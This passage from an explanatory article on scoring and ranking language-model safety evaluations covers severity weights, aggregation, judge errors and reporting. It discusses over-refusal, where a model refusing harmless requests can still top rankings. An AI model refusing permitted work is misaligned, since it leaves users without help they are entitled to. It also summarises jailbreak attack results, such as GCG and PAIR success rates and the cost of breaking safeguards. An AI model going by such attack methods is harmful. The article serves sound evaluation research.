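Suppose model A fails on 8 of 100 prompts, all minor, and model B fails on 3, all grave. Their ASRs are 8% and 3%, so B looks safer. If a minor failure counts as 1 and a grave one as w, the severity-weighted score is

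**weighted score = (minor failures + w × grave failures) / number of prompts**

This gives 8/100 for A and 3w/100 for B. The two are equal when w is 8/3, or about 2.67.

| Weight of a grave failure | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | B |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | B |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | A |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.30 | A |

B therefore looks safer unless a grave failure counts more than 2.67 times as much as a minor one. Most people would probably use a far higher ratio if the minor failure were an insult and the grave one were help with a weapon.

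Numbered severity levels show which failures are worse but not by how much, so they are not weights. On a five-level scale, an evaluator who multiplied by the level would count each of B's level 3 failures as three of A's level 1 failures, and A would look safer. If A's failures were at level 2 instead, each of B's would count as only 1.5 of A's, and B would look safer.

A large weight also makes the score depend on very few responses. Three failures in 100 independent prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. At a weight of 10, B's measured score is 0.30, but its true score could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.85. Model A's lack of grave failures is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so the test doesn't establish that B is more prone to them. Adding more prompts about grave harms would help settle this, but raising the weight would not.

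### Who sets the weights

Model developers have begun to write severity scales. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks. Anthropic said no agreed framework existed. According to Quartz (2026), the company is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on an industry-wide version with four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could weaponise it, and how easy it is to find.

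In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating with similar criteria. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating follows the style of CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. Both schemes rate attacks rather than models, so neither specifies how many minor failures equal a grave one.

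A developer also has an interest in having flaws in its own product rated as less serious. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how serious their findings are. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to have its own process for assessing severity.

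There is little evidence on how closely experts agree about the severity of a failure. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* covers 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model uses it to grade real incidents, and agrees with the expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other. Without a figure for how closely the experts agree, that could be close or poor agreement.

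Ordinary people disagree in systematic ways about how harmful a prompt is. *PluriHarms* (Li et al., 2026) found that people's education and experience of toxic content helped to explain these disagreements, so a different panel could produce different weights. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Socio-Technical Harms in LLMs* describes a broader process, in which philosophers, legal scholars and social scientists helped to develop a list of harms and 250 lay people answered a survey to calibrate it. This process gives the list more legitimacy than one company's judgement, but it can't make people with different values agree.

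Severity can also depend on who receives the answer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice, using both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The rating for the same advice fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 when the model was also given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The study did not validate these ratings against a large set of human labels, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But advice to take on debt is more dangerous for someone who already can't pay the rent, and a single weight for each prompt can't reflect that difference.

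### How likely someone is to carry it out

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, argue that severity is not enough, because some harms are much easier to carry out than others. They define

**expected harm = severity × probability that someone carries out the harm, given the response**

They estimate the probability from the "execution cost", which covers expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. A language model rates each request on this scale from 1 to 5. Writing a threatening message is level 1, creating custom malware is 3 and developing a biological weapon is 5. The model also assigns a severity level, with help for ordinary scams at 2 and threats to civilisation at 5.

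Chen and colleagues found that models more reliably refuse to help with harms that are hard to carry out than with easy ones. In one test on SORRY-Bench, a model from OpenAI's gpt-oss family fulfilled 6.9% of requests at severity level 3 and cost level 1, but none at the same severity and cost level 5, where a higher cost level means the harm is harder to carry out. They think models should do the opposite, because the easier of two equally severe harms is more likely to happen.

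They also found that common benchmarks contain too many difficult requests. Harmful requests had an average cost of 1.13 and 1.35 in two large collections of real conversations, but between 1.5 and 2.1 in four benchmarks. A model could therefore earn a good score by refusing requests that few people make.

The idea is sound, but nobody could calculate a model's expected harm from the paper alone, because Chen and colleagues state only that the probability falls as the cost rises and give no formula. The labels are also approximate. In a check against 115 human labels, the language model chose the same cost level 68% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The paper reports no similar check for severity.

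A more basic problem is that the cost label is assigned to the request, while the formula requires the probability of harm given the response. A good answer may supply expertise an attacker lacks and so make the harm easier to carry out, but the label would be the same for a vague answer.

Five-level scales are also too narrow to compare very different harms. If one harm is 10,000 times as damaging as another and 1,000 times less likely, its expected harm is still ten times as large. Multiplying severity and likelihood levels can't produce that result, because level 5 counts only five times as much as level 1. The argument for refusing easier harms more firmly therefore holds for requests of equal severity, but not necessarily for comparing a scam with a biological weapon.

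### An average or a limit

Any weighted average lets good results make up for bad ones. If a grave failure has 10 times the weight of a minor one, a developer could offset one new grave failure by fixing ten minor ones. This may be reasonable for insults and small scams, but it is hard to defend if the grave failure could help someone start an epidemic. The alternative is a limit under which a single catastrophic response fails the model, however good its average.

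A measure of the worst cases falls between the two. *SHARP* (2026), which tests for social harms, reports the average risk and CVaR95, which is roughly the average of the worst 5% of results. At a weight of 2, the worst five of A's 100 results average 1, and B's worst five average (2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/5, or 1.2. A looks safer by this measure, although B had the better overall average at the same weight. The break-even weight drops from 2.67 to 1.67, so the worst-case measure penalizes grave failures more heavily but still depends on the weight.

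With a limit, nobody has to choose a weight, but someone still has to decide which harms the limit covers. It also needs a fixed number of attempts, because almost any model may eventually fail if a tester keeps trying. One false alarm could make a safe model fail, so a person should read every response that the judge flags as catastrophic.

A model that passes such a test may still fail. Showing that the true failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses without a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a seemingly safe model can still produce rare harmful outputs once millions of people use it. The paper offers a more efficient way to estimate these rates, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

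Averages suit harms that people would trade against each other, but for catastrophic harms a limit still seems better, provided the evaluator states how many attempts the model withstood.

### When yes or no is enough

Yes-or-no labels are simpler and cheaper. They are also easier to agree on, because every extra level adds another boundary for people to disagree about. When Chu and colleagues checked JADES against human labellers on 400 responses, the system and the labellers disagreed on 55 when grading used three levels but on only six when it used two. Some improvement was inevitable, because merging two levels can remove disagreements but never add any.

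Grading is also less informative if the judge rarely uses the middle of the scale. Huang and colleagues found that scores from the StrongREJECT and PAIR judges clustered at the extremes. Using a cut-off to turn such scores into pass or fail loses little information.

The difference in cost between graded and yes-or-no labels matters more when people do the rating than when machines do. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen attacks on their 313 prompts and grade the responses by machine for less than a dollar, but collecting human ratings for 1,361 responses used up their $2,500 budget. A yes-or-no label is also the right choice when a policy forbids any compliance, as with sexual content involving children.

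An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both by grading the severity of each request once, before testing, and then labelling the responses yes or no. The evaluator can reuse the same severity grades for every model. The weakness is that a response can be more or less severe than the request. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared human severity labels for prompts and responses on a four-level scale. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Many of the 61% were probably refusals or harmless answers, which a yes-or-no judge would pass anyway. The 3% are harder to deal with because some were responses to harmless prompts in which the model added harmful detail that nobody had asked for, and a test made up only of harmful requests would miss them.

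## Combining the results and ranking models

Testing several models on several prompt sets produces a table of results. The rule for combining each model's results into one score can change which model ranks first, even if every result is correct.

### Averages, worst scores and grades

The simplest way to combine benchmark scores is a plain average. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for Stanford's public safety leaderboard, averaging five scores between 0 and 1, where higher is safer. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam measure how a model handles attempts to get harmful answers, and BBQ measures social bias. XSTest mixes 200 harmful requests with 250 harmless ones that look harmful, so a model also loses points there for refusing harmless requests (over-refusal).

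The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the five scores for six models as they stood in November 2025. The table gives the HarmBench scores and several ways of combining all five:

| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four | Mean of all five | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
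| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

Grok 4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench, but its respectable mean of 0.84 hides this. The table also shows that equal weights don't give benchmarks equal influence. HarmBench scores differ by up to 0.58, which moves the mean by up to 0.116, while XSTest scores differ by at most 0.04, which moves it by less than 0.01. The mean therefore ranks the models as HarmBench alone would, except that Gemini and Llama change places.

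An evaluator could rescale the five benchmarks so that the models' scores are equally spread out on each. But on XSTest this would magnify differences of one or two points that may be due to chance.

The average also depends on which results it includes. Stanford's leaderboard testers send Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench requests directly, without attacks. When Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models with attack prompts made with GCG, HarmBench scores fell by an average of 26%, and GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third place to sixth.

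A stricter rule is to use only a model's lowest score. This prevents good results from making up for a bad one, but it is sensitive to chance. Suppose a model violates the rules 2% of the time in each of 12 categories, and each category has 100 prompts. Its worst measured category would show a rate of 5% or more almost half the time. A model tested on more categories would also tend to have a lower minimum score than an equally safe model tested on fewer.

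The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a low score lowers it more than it lowers a plain average. HiveTrace uses it to rank guard models, which filter harmful content. In the HELM Safety table, switching to the harmonic mean lowers Grok 4's score from 0.84 to 0.74 and leaves GPT-5's unchanged.

#### A grade relative to other models

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that testers compare a model's share of violating responses with that of a reference system. The reference combines the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that the reference system violates the standard in 2% of its responses:

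| Grade | Violating responses | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | Over 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Under 1% |
| Excellent | Under 0.1%, whatever the reference | Under 0.1% |

Of the 15 systems on the results page for version 1.0, four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. One model graded Good may violate the standard three times as often as another with the same grade. Two models with violation rates of 0.99% and 1.01% would get different grades.

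An unchanged model's grade can also change if the reference rate does. If the reference rate fell from 2% to 1%, a model at 0.8% would drop from Very Good to Good. MLCommons therefore requires anyone who quotes an overall grade to give the benchmark's version and the date they retrieved the result.

Only the top grade has a fixed limit, and no system on the version 1.0 page reached it. Meeting the limit also requires a very accurate judge, because its false alarms alone must stay below one response in 1,000.

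MLCommons reports the difference between a model's ordinary results and its results under attack, rather than averaging the two. It calls this difference the resilience gap. It found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on the ordinary test.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%, so it wins any ranking based on ASR alone. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that tries to avoid this problem. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. If harmful requests carry weight w, such a score is

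**score = w × harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × harmless requests answered**

In an invented example, Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while Model B scores 90% on both. If the combined score gives harmful requests a weight of w and harmless ones 1 − w, A ranks higher when 0.98w + 0.60(1 − w) > 0.90, which simplifies to 0.38w > 0.30. A therefore ranks higher only if harmful requests carry more than about 79% of the weight.

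| Weight of harmful requests | Model A | Model B | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0% | 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 86.6% | 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 90.4% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 94.2% | 90% | 90% |
| 98% | 97.2% | 90% | 98% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 90% | 100% |

Including harmless requests in the score doesn't help if they get very little weight. When harmful requests get more than about 97% of the weight, the model that refuses everything scores higher than the other two.

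The right weight depends partly on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Model A would fulfil 20 of the harmful requests and B would fulfil 100, but A would refuse 399,600 harmless requests, compared with 99,900 for B. Choosing A therefore prevents 80 harmful answers but adds 299,700 refusals of harmless requests, or about 3,700 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be a good trade if the harmful answers would help someone make a biological weapon, but a bad one if they are rude poems. A buyer can't tell from a weight of 79% which trade the score implies.

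In HELM Safety, the harmless XSTest requests account for about 11% of the total score. A model that refused all of them but was otherwise perfect would score 0.89, higher than R1 or Grok 4. A model that refused every request in all five benchmarks would score about 0.69, assuming full marks for refusing harmful requests. It would lose most of its points on BBQ, because it would never choose an answer.

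### How an average can hide a critical failure

An average can rank a model higher although it is worse on the part that matters most. Let the critical part of a test have weight w and the rest 1 − w. Model X scores d points lower than model Y on the critical part and e points higher on the rest. Then

**X's average − Y's average = (1 − w)e − wd**

X therefore ranks higher whenever e is greater than wd/(1 − w). A heavier weight for severe harms makes this less likely, but for any weight below 100%, some combination of d and e meets the condition.

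In an average of five equally weighted scores, each has a weight w of 20%, so an advantage of just over 5 points on the other four outweighs a 20-point deficit on the critical one. This happens on a small scale in the HELM Safety table, where Gemini scored 0.01 lower than Llama on HarmBench but slightly more than 0.01 higher on the other four, and has the higher average.

Overall grades have the same weakness. If the AILuminate reference violated the standard in 2% of responses in each of 12 equally large categories, a model with rates of 1% in 11 categories and 8% in the last would have an overall rate of about 1.6%. It would be graded Good overall but Poor in the last category. MLCommons publishes category grades as well as the overall grade, so readers can find such a failure.

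*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses the same problem in software that reads invoices and bank statements. A missing minus sign is much more serious than a misread letter in a paragraph, but an average error rate can give them equal weight. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for critical errors. Whatever its average error rate, a system passes only if the upper end of the confidence range for its critical error rate is below that limit. By this rule, a language model with no failures on 400 prompts would still fail a 0.5% limit, because its true failure rate could be as high as 0.75%.

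### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

An average is easiest to interpret if all its parts measure the same quality. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety benchmarks measure the same quality, using responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three test truthfulness (TruthfulQA), over-refusal (OR-Bench-Hard) and how models handle sensitive health requests (Health-ORSC).

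Item response theory comes from the design of school and psychological tests. It estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. In the two-parameter version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the probability that a model gives the response a benchmark rewards is

**P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))**

where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the prompt is less useful for telling the two models apart.

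Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying qualities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. This step covered the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt.

A single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models and fitted poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of error, was 0.32, and researchers usually want a value below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three-factor version passed one common test of fit, but its RMSEA was still too high. Other methods supported two factors, so the safest conclusion is that these benchmarks measure at least two things.

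Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They caution that these names only summarize which benchmarks go together. The contextual harm factor consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are also the only two benchmarks scored by phrase matching. Some of what the two benchmarks share may therefore come from the scoring method.

#### Over-refusal and the direction of a score

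The clearest result is that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Models that did well on HarmBench usually did well on SORRY-Bench too, with a correlation of 0.89. But both benchmarks had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal benchmark where a model earns points by answering harmless requests.

A plain average of the eight benchmarks can rise when a model becomes stricter, even if it also refuses many more harmless requests. If a model gained 10 points on each of the five refusal benchmarks, lost 40 on OR-Bench-Hard and stayed the same on the other two, its average would rise by 1.25 points. Adding another benchmark like HarmBench would make the increase larger.

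Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, prove a limit on what an average of two conflicting scores can show. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, no choice of positive weights can make their average correlate with both of them by more than

**√((1 + ρ) / 2)**

When ρ is −0.7, this is about 0.39, so the average would be a weak indicator of how a model did on at least one of the two tests.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues next combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and tried to recover the models' full ranking from 25 prompts, choosing each prompt according to the model's earlier responses. The rank correlation with the full result was 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing harmless requests earned points, the correlation rose to 0.96. The same reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82 when they used 25 random prompts to recover the ranking on all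 eight benchmarks.

The reversed composite is easier to estimate because it measures one thing, how readily a model refuses. But a model that refused everything would come first, so it isn't a better safety score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe composites of opposed scores as incoherent, which seems too harsh. Profit is revenue minus costs, and it is useful even though revenue and costs usually rise together. A buyer who wants a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones should keep the original composite, test more prompts and look at both component scores.

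### A constant answer that beat five models

A composite can also fail because of how one of its parts is calculated. In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether each of 571 records of agents' actions is safe or unsafe. R-Judge's headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

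A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that really are unsafe, and its score is

**F1 = 2π / (1 + π)**

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records (π) is 52.7%, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. If 80% of the records had been unsafe, labeling them all unsafe would have scored 0.89.

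F1 does not directly count the safe records a model correctly passes. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 97% of the safe records but caught only about 55% of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702, barely above the constant answer's. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, was 76% for o3-mini and is always 50% for a constant answer. An evaluator can find this kind of flaw in a metric by scoring two imaginary models, one that always refuses or flags and one that never does.

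Wang and colleagues also found that a weak model can look safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, but it recognised the fewest safe records in R-Judge and was among the worst at resisting hidden instructions in InjecAgent. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a good safety score. Averaging that score with the others would produce a number that reflects lack of skill as well as safety.

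#### A correlation that vanished

Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off in results for seven models. Models that completed less of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm were worse at recognising safe records in R-Judge, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

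The two abilities could still be related, because the correlation across the 18 models ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out. But the result is a good reason not to choose weights, or drop a benchmark as redundant, based on a pattern in a handful of models. The link Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between strictness and over-refusal is better supported because it comes from 134 models.

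AgentHarm safety scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test using StrongREJECT prompts, after adjustment for the models' general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so averaging them makes more sense than averaging either with R-Judge.

### The case for one number

A buyer has to choose a product, a regulator has to decide whether a model passes, and a developer whether a new version is ready. MLCommons names developers, purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers as the users of its benchmarks. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons argued for grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

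The alternative to an index is to publish each result separately, as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does for 17 benchmarks. Its report on Gemini 4 Neon, for example, gives 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks. This is more informative than an index, but anyone choosing between two models must still weigh the results. A published formula at least lets other people check and change the weights, which they can't do when someone relies on a general impression.

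Large gaps between models often remain after such changes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. No plausible change in weights would make Grok and Gemini look as secure as the other two on this test.

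Sometimes the weights don't affect which of two models ranks higher. GPT-5 scored at least as high as Grok 4 on every HELM Safety benchmark and higher on four of the five, so no set of positive weights could put Grok 4 ahead.

The choice of weights can change which model ranks first when the top models score close together. Sha and Zhao tested 10,000 random sets of weights on a leaderboard that ranked 4,576 models by six capability benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Even with weights close to equal, the leader changed in 12%. A small change in weights is more likely to produce a new leader with so many models near the top than it would among six models. Still, the result shows that first place can depend on an unjustified choice of weights.

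A single score is therefore a sound basis for a decision if its weights match the user's priorities, the model passes any separate limit for catastrophic harms, and the gap between models' scores is larger than the uncertainty. It also works well for comparing two versions of one model on the same test, if the developer checks that any increase in refusals didn't come from refusing harmless requests.

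### Giving ranges of ranks and tiers

An evaluator can report the best and worst rank a model could have under any reasonable weights, instead of a single rank. The evaluator first sets limits on the weights, for example that each benchmark must carry between 10% and 40% of the total. For each pair of models, the evaluator then puts as much weight as the limits allow on the benchmarks where the lower-ranked model does best relative to the other. If that model still scores lower, no permitted weights can reverse the pair's order.

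Applied to the HELM Safety scores, this gives:

| Model | Rank with equal weights | Each weight 10% to 40% | Each weight 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 3–4 | 3–5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 6 | 5–6 |

With the narrower limits, only Gemini and Llama can swap places, though Claude can tie with GPT-5. With the wider limits, every model's rank is uncertain, but Grok 4 cannot rank above fifth. The published scores have only two decimals, so exact scores could change the results for the closest pairs.

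These ranges don't allow for chance in the choice of prompts. For that, the evaluator can test every pair of models for a significant difference. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. Here are five invented models, each tested on its own random sample of 400 prompts:

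| Model | ASR | Rank range, each pair tested at 5% | Rank range after Holm–Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Q | 4% | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| R | 5% | 2–3 | 1–4 |
| S | 9% | 4 | 3–4 |
| T | 20% | 5 | 5 |

The correction matters because comparing every pair of five models takes ten tests. If all the models answer the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison can narrow the ranges.

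Tiers are easier to read than overlapping ranges, but they need a clear rule. In the uncorrected results, P is significantly better than R, but Q isn't significantly different from either, so there is no good place to divide the three. A cautious rule is to start a new tier only where every model above the line is significantly better than every model below it. Without the correction, this rule puts P, Q and R in the first tier, S in the second and T in the third. With the correction, P, Q, R and S share one tier and T is in a second.

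To account for uncertainty in both the prompts and the weights, an evaluator can resample the prompts many times, draw a new set of permitted weights each time, and record every model's rank. The evaluator then publishes the range that contains 95% of each model's ranks. Repeating this process with a second judge, or with reworded instructions for the first, shows whether the ranges are still too narrow.

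## Reporting a score and checking a published one

Readers can check a score, or recalculate it with other weights or another judge, only if the evaluators publish how they produced it. The table lists what to publish, in the order evaluators make the choices. The last column shows what it takes to add a missing item after the test.

| Step | What to publish | Who recommends it | Adding it later |
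|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The quantity the score estimates: which requests, which attacker, what counts as success | Chouldechova and colleagues | No data needed |
| Prompts | The full set, or a fixed subset and the rule for choosing it; a check that answering each prompt breaks the policy | Beyer and colleagues; Chouldechova and colleagues | Saved prompts for the check; new responses for a larger set |
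| Attacks and attempts | Every setting tried, with its ASR; matched limits on responses per goal | Maple and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues | Saved responses, unless the limit has to rise |
| Sampling and software | Decoding settings, system prompt, chat template, numerical precision, response length | Beyer and colleagues | New responses to test other settings |
| Judge | Model, exact instructions and cut-off; error rates for each target model and attack | Beyer and colleagues; Chouldechova and colleagues | Saved responses and human labels |
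| Severity | The weights, or a separate limit for the gravest failures | Lonkar | Saved responses |
| Aggregation | How attempts become one result per goal, and how those results become the headline score; over-refusal beside it | Chouldechova and colleagues; Beyer and colleagues | Saved labels; new responses for over-refusal |
| Uncertainty | An interval for every score and every gap | Beyer and colleagues | Saved labels; new responses to measure variation between runs |

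Lonkar proposed the separate limit for software that reads financial documents, so using it for chat models extends the original proposal. A leaderboard can also publish a range of ranks for each model, which can be calculated from saved labels alone.

The last column applies only if the evaluator kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that without such records it is often impossible to repair a flawed comparison afterwards, and they ran their own experiments because the existing logs were not enough. An evaluator should therefore store the goal, the exact prompt, the settings, the full response and the judge's verdict for every attempt.

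Even careful researchers leave gaps in their reporting. Nguyen and colleagues insist that judges can be compared fairly only on the same saved responses, but the thesis their study grew out of doesn't fully say which candidate responses each judge received. Its formula for the StrongREJECT score also leaves out the rescaling step. A reader with the code and the saved responses could settle both points in minutes.

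### Details that seem too small to report

The software settings look like the dullest row of the table, but they can move a score as much as a change of attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in six ways, each of which a competent researcher might have chosen. They varied the chat template (the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply), the filter that decides which tokens the attack may use, and the precision of the model's weights:

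| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's chat template | 85% |
| Meta's chat template, looser filter from the nanoGCG software | 78% |
| Meta's chat template | 77% |
| Meta's chat template, unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Meta's chat template, weights compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

All six results are for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, and they span 38 percentage points. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single space before the model's answer cut the ASR by 28%. Such mistakes are hard to find because the space doesn't appear in the printed response.

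The same paper also recommends holding either the effort or the success rate constant when comparing attacks, since GCG looks inefficient at its default settings but succeeds on many goals in far fewer steps. Researchers should report single-attempt and many-attempt results separately, and allow for the judge's false alarms in the many-attempt results. The judge should read the whole response up to the point where the model stops, as a user would. HarmBench limits responses to 512 tokens, so it tests something slightly different.

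Some tests make a defence look stronger than it is. Most attacks that search for a prompt automatically try to make the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here". A model that usually opens its answers differently is harder to push towards that phrase, so its robustness is overestimated. Training on the attack's target phrases can have a similar effect. R2D2, a defence that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, also resists AutoDAN, which aims for the same phrases. PAIR relies on those phrases much less, so it still gets past R2D2. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping benchmarks' training and test prompts separate and regularly releasing new, unseen prompts, perhaps every quarter.

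They recommend reporting results from at least two popular judges and reading about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. They compared HarmBench's classifier with a StrongREJECT judge on almost 5.3 million responses. The difference between the two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 24% between models, even though the four models in that comparison all descended from Mistral 7B.

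### A worked check

Suppose an evaluator reports ASRs of 12% for model A and 18% for model B, each with one attempt on 400 prompts. If the two sets of prompts are independent random samples, the 95% margin for the gap is

**±1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/400 + 0.18 × 0.82/400) = ±4.9 points**

The gap is therefore between about 1 and 11 points. It excludes zero, and most papers would report that A is significantly safer.

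If both models answered the same 400 prompts, the evaluator should use a paired test, because some prompts are harder than others for every model. Let b be the number of prompts on which the judge flagged only A, and c the number on which it flagged only B. The margin becomes

**±1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

The judge flagged 48 of A's responses and 72 of B's. If it flagged both models on 30 of the prompts, then it flagged only A on 18 (b) and only B on 42 (c), and the margin shrinks to ±3.7 points.

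Both calculations take the judge's labels as correct. Suppose human labels show that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on A's responses, but 0.90 and 0.10 on B's. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives

**A: (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 10.8%**

**B: (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10.0%**

The order has reversed. In whole responses, the judge did the following:

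| Out of 400 responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, truly harmful | 30 | 36 |
| Flagged, harmless | 18 | 36 |
| Passed, truly harmful | 13 | 4 |
| All flagged | 48 | 72 |
| All truly harmful | 43 | 40 |

Half of the judge's flags on B were false alarms, and it missed almost a third of A's harmful responses. Pooling the labels and using the average error rates (0.80 and 0.075) for both models would have given 6.2% for A and 14.5% for B. This would have widened the apparent gap between the models, even though they produce harmful responses at the same rate.

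The reversed order is no more trustworthy than the original one. If people had found nine false alarms among 100 of B's harmless responses instead of ten, B's corrected rate would be 11.1% and A would look safer again. The margins, treating the prompts as independent samples, show how little the evaluator knows:

| Calculation | A's rate minus B's | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels taken as correct | −6.0 points | ±4.9 |
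| Corrected, error rates known exactly | +0.8 points | ±6.8 |
| Corrected, rates from 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful responses per model | +0.8 points | ±7.5 |
| Corrected, rates from 100 responses of each kind per model | +0.8 points | ±11.3 |

With 100 labels of each kind, the true gap could range from A being about 10 points safer to B being about 12 points safer. The evaluator should withdraw the claim that A is safer, but shouldn't claim that B is safer either.

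Pairing would help here too, but pairing the judge's raw labels only makes the evaluator more confident in a misleading gap. To combine pairing with the correction, the evaluator can repeatedly resample both the prompts and the human-labelled responses, recalculating the corrected gap each time. The two models' results for each prompt stay together in every resample.

### What developers publish

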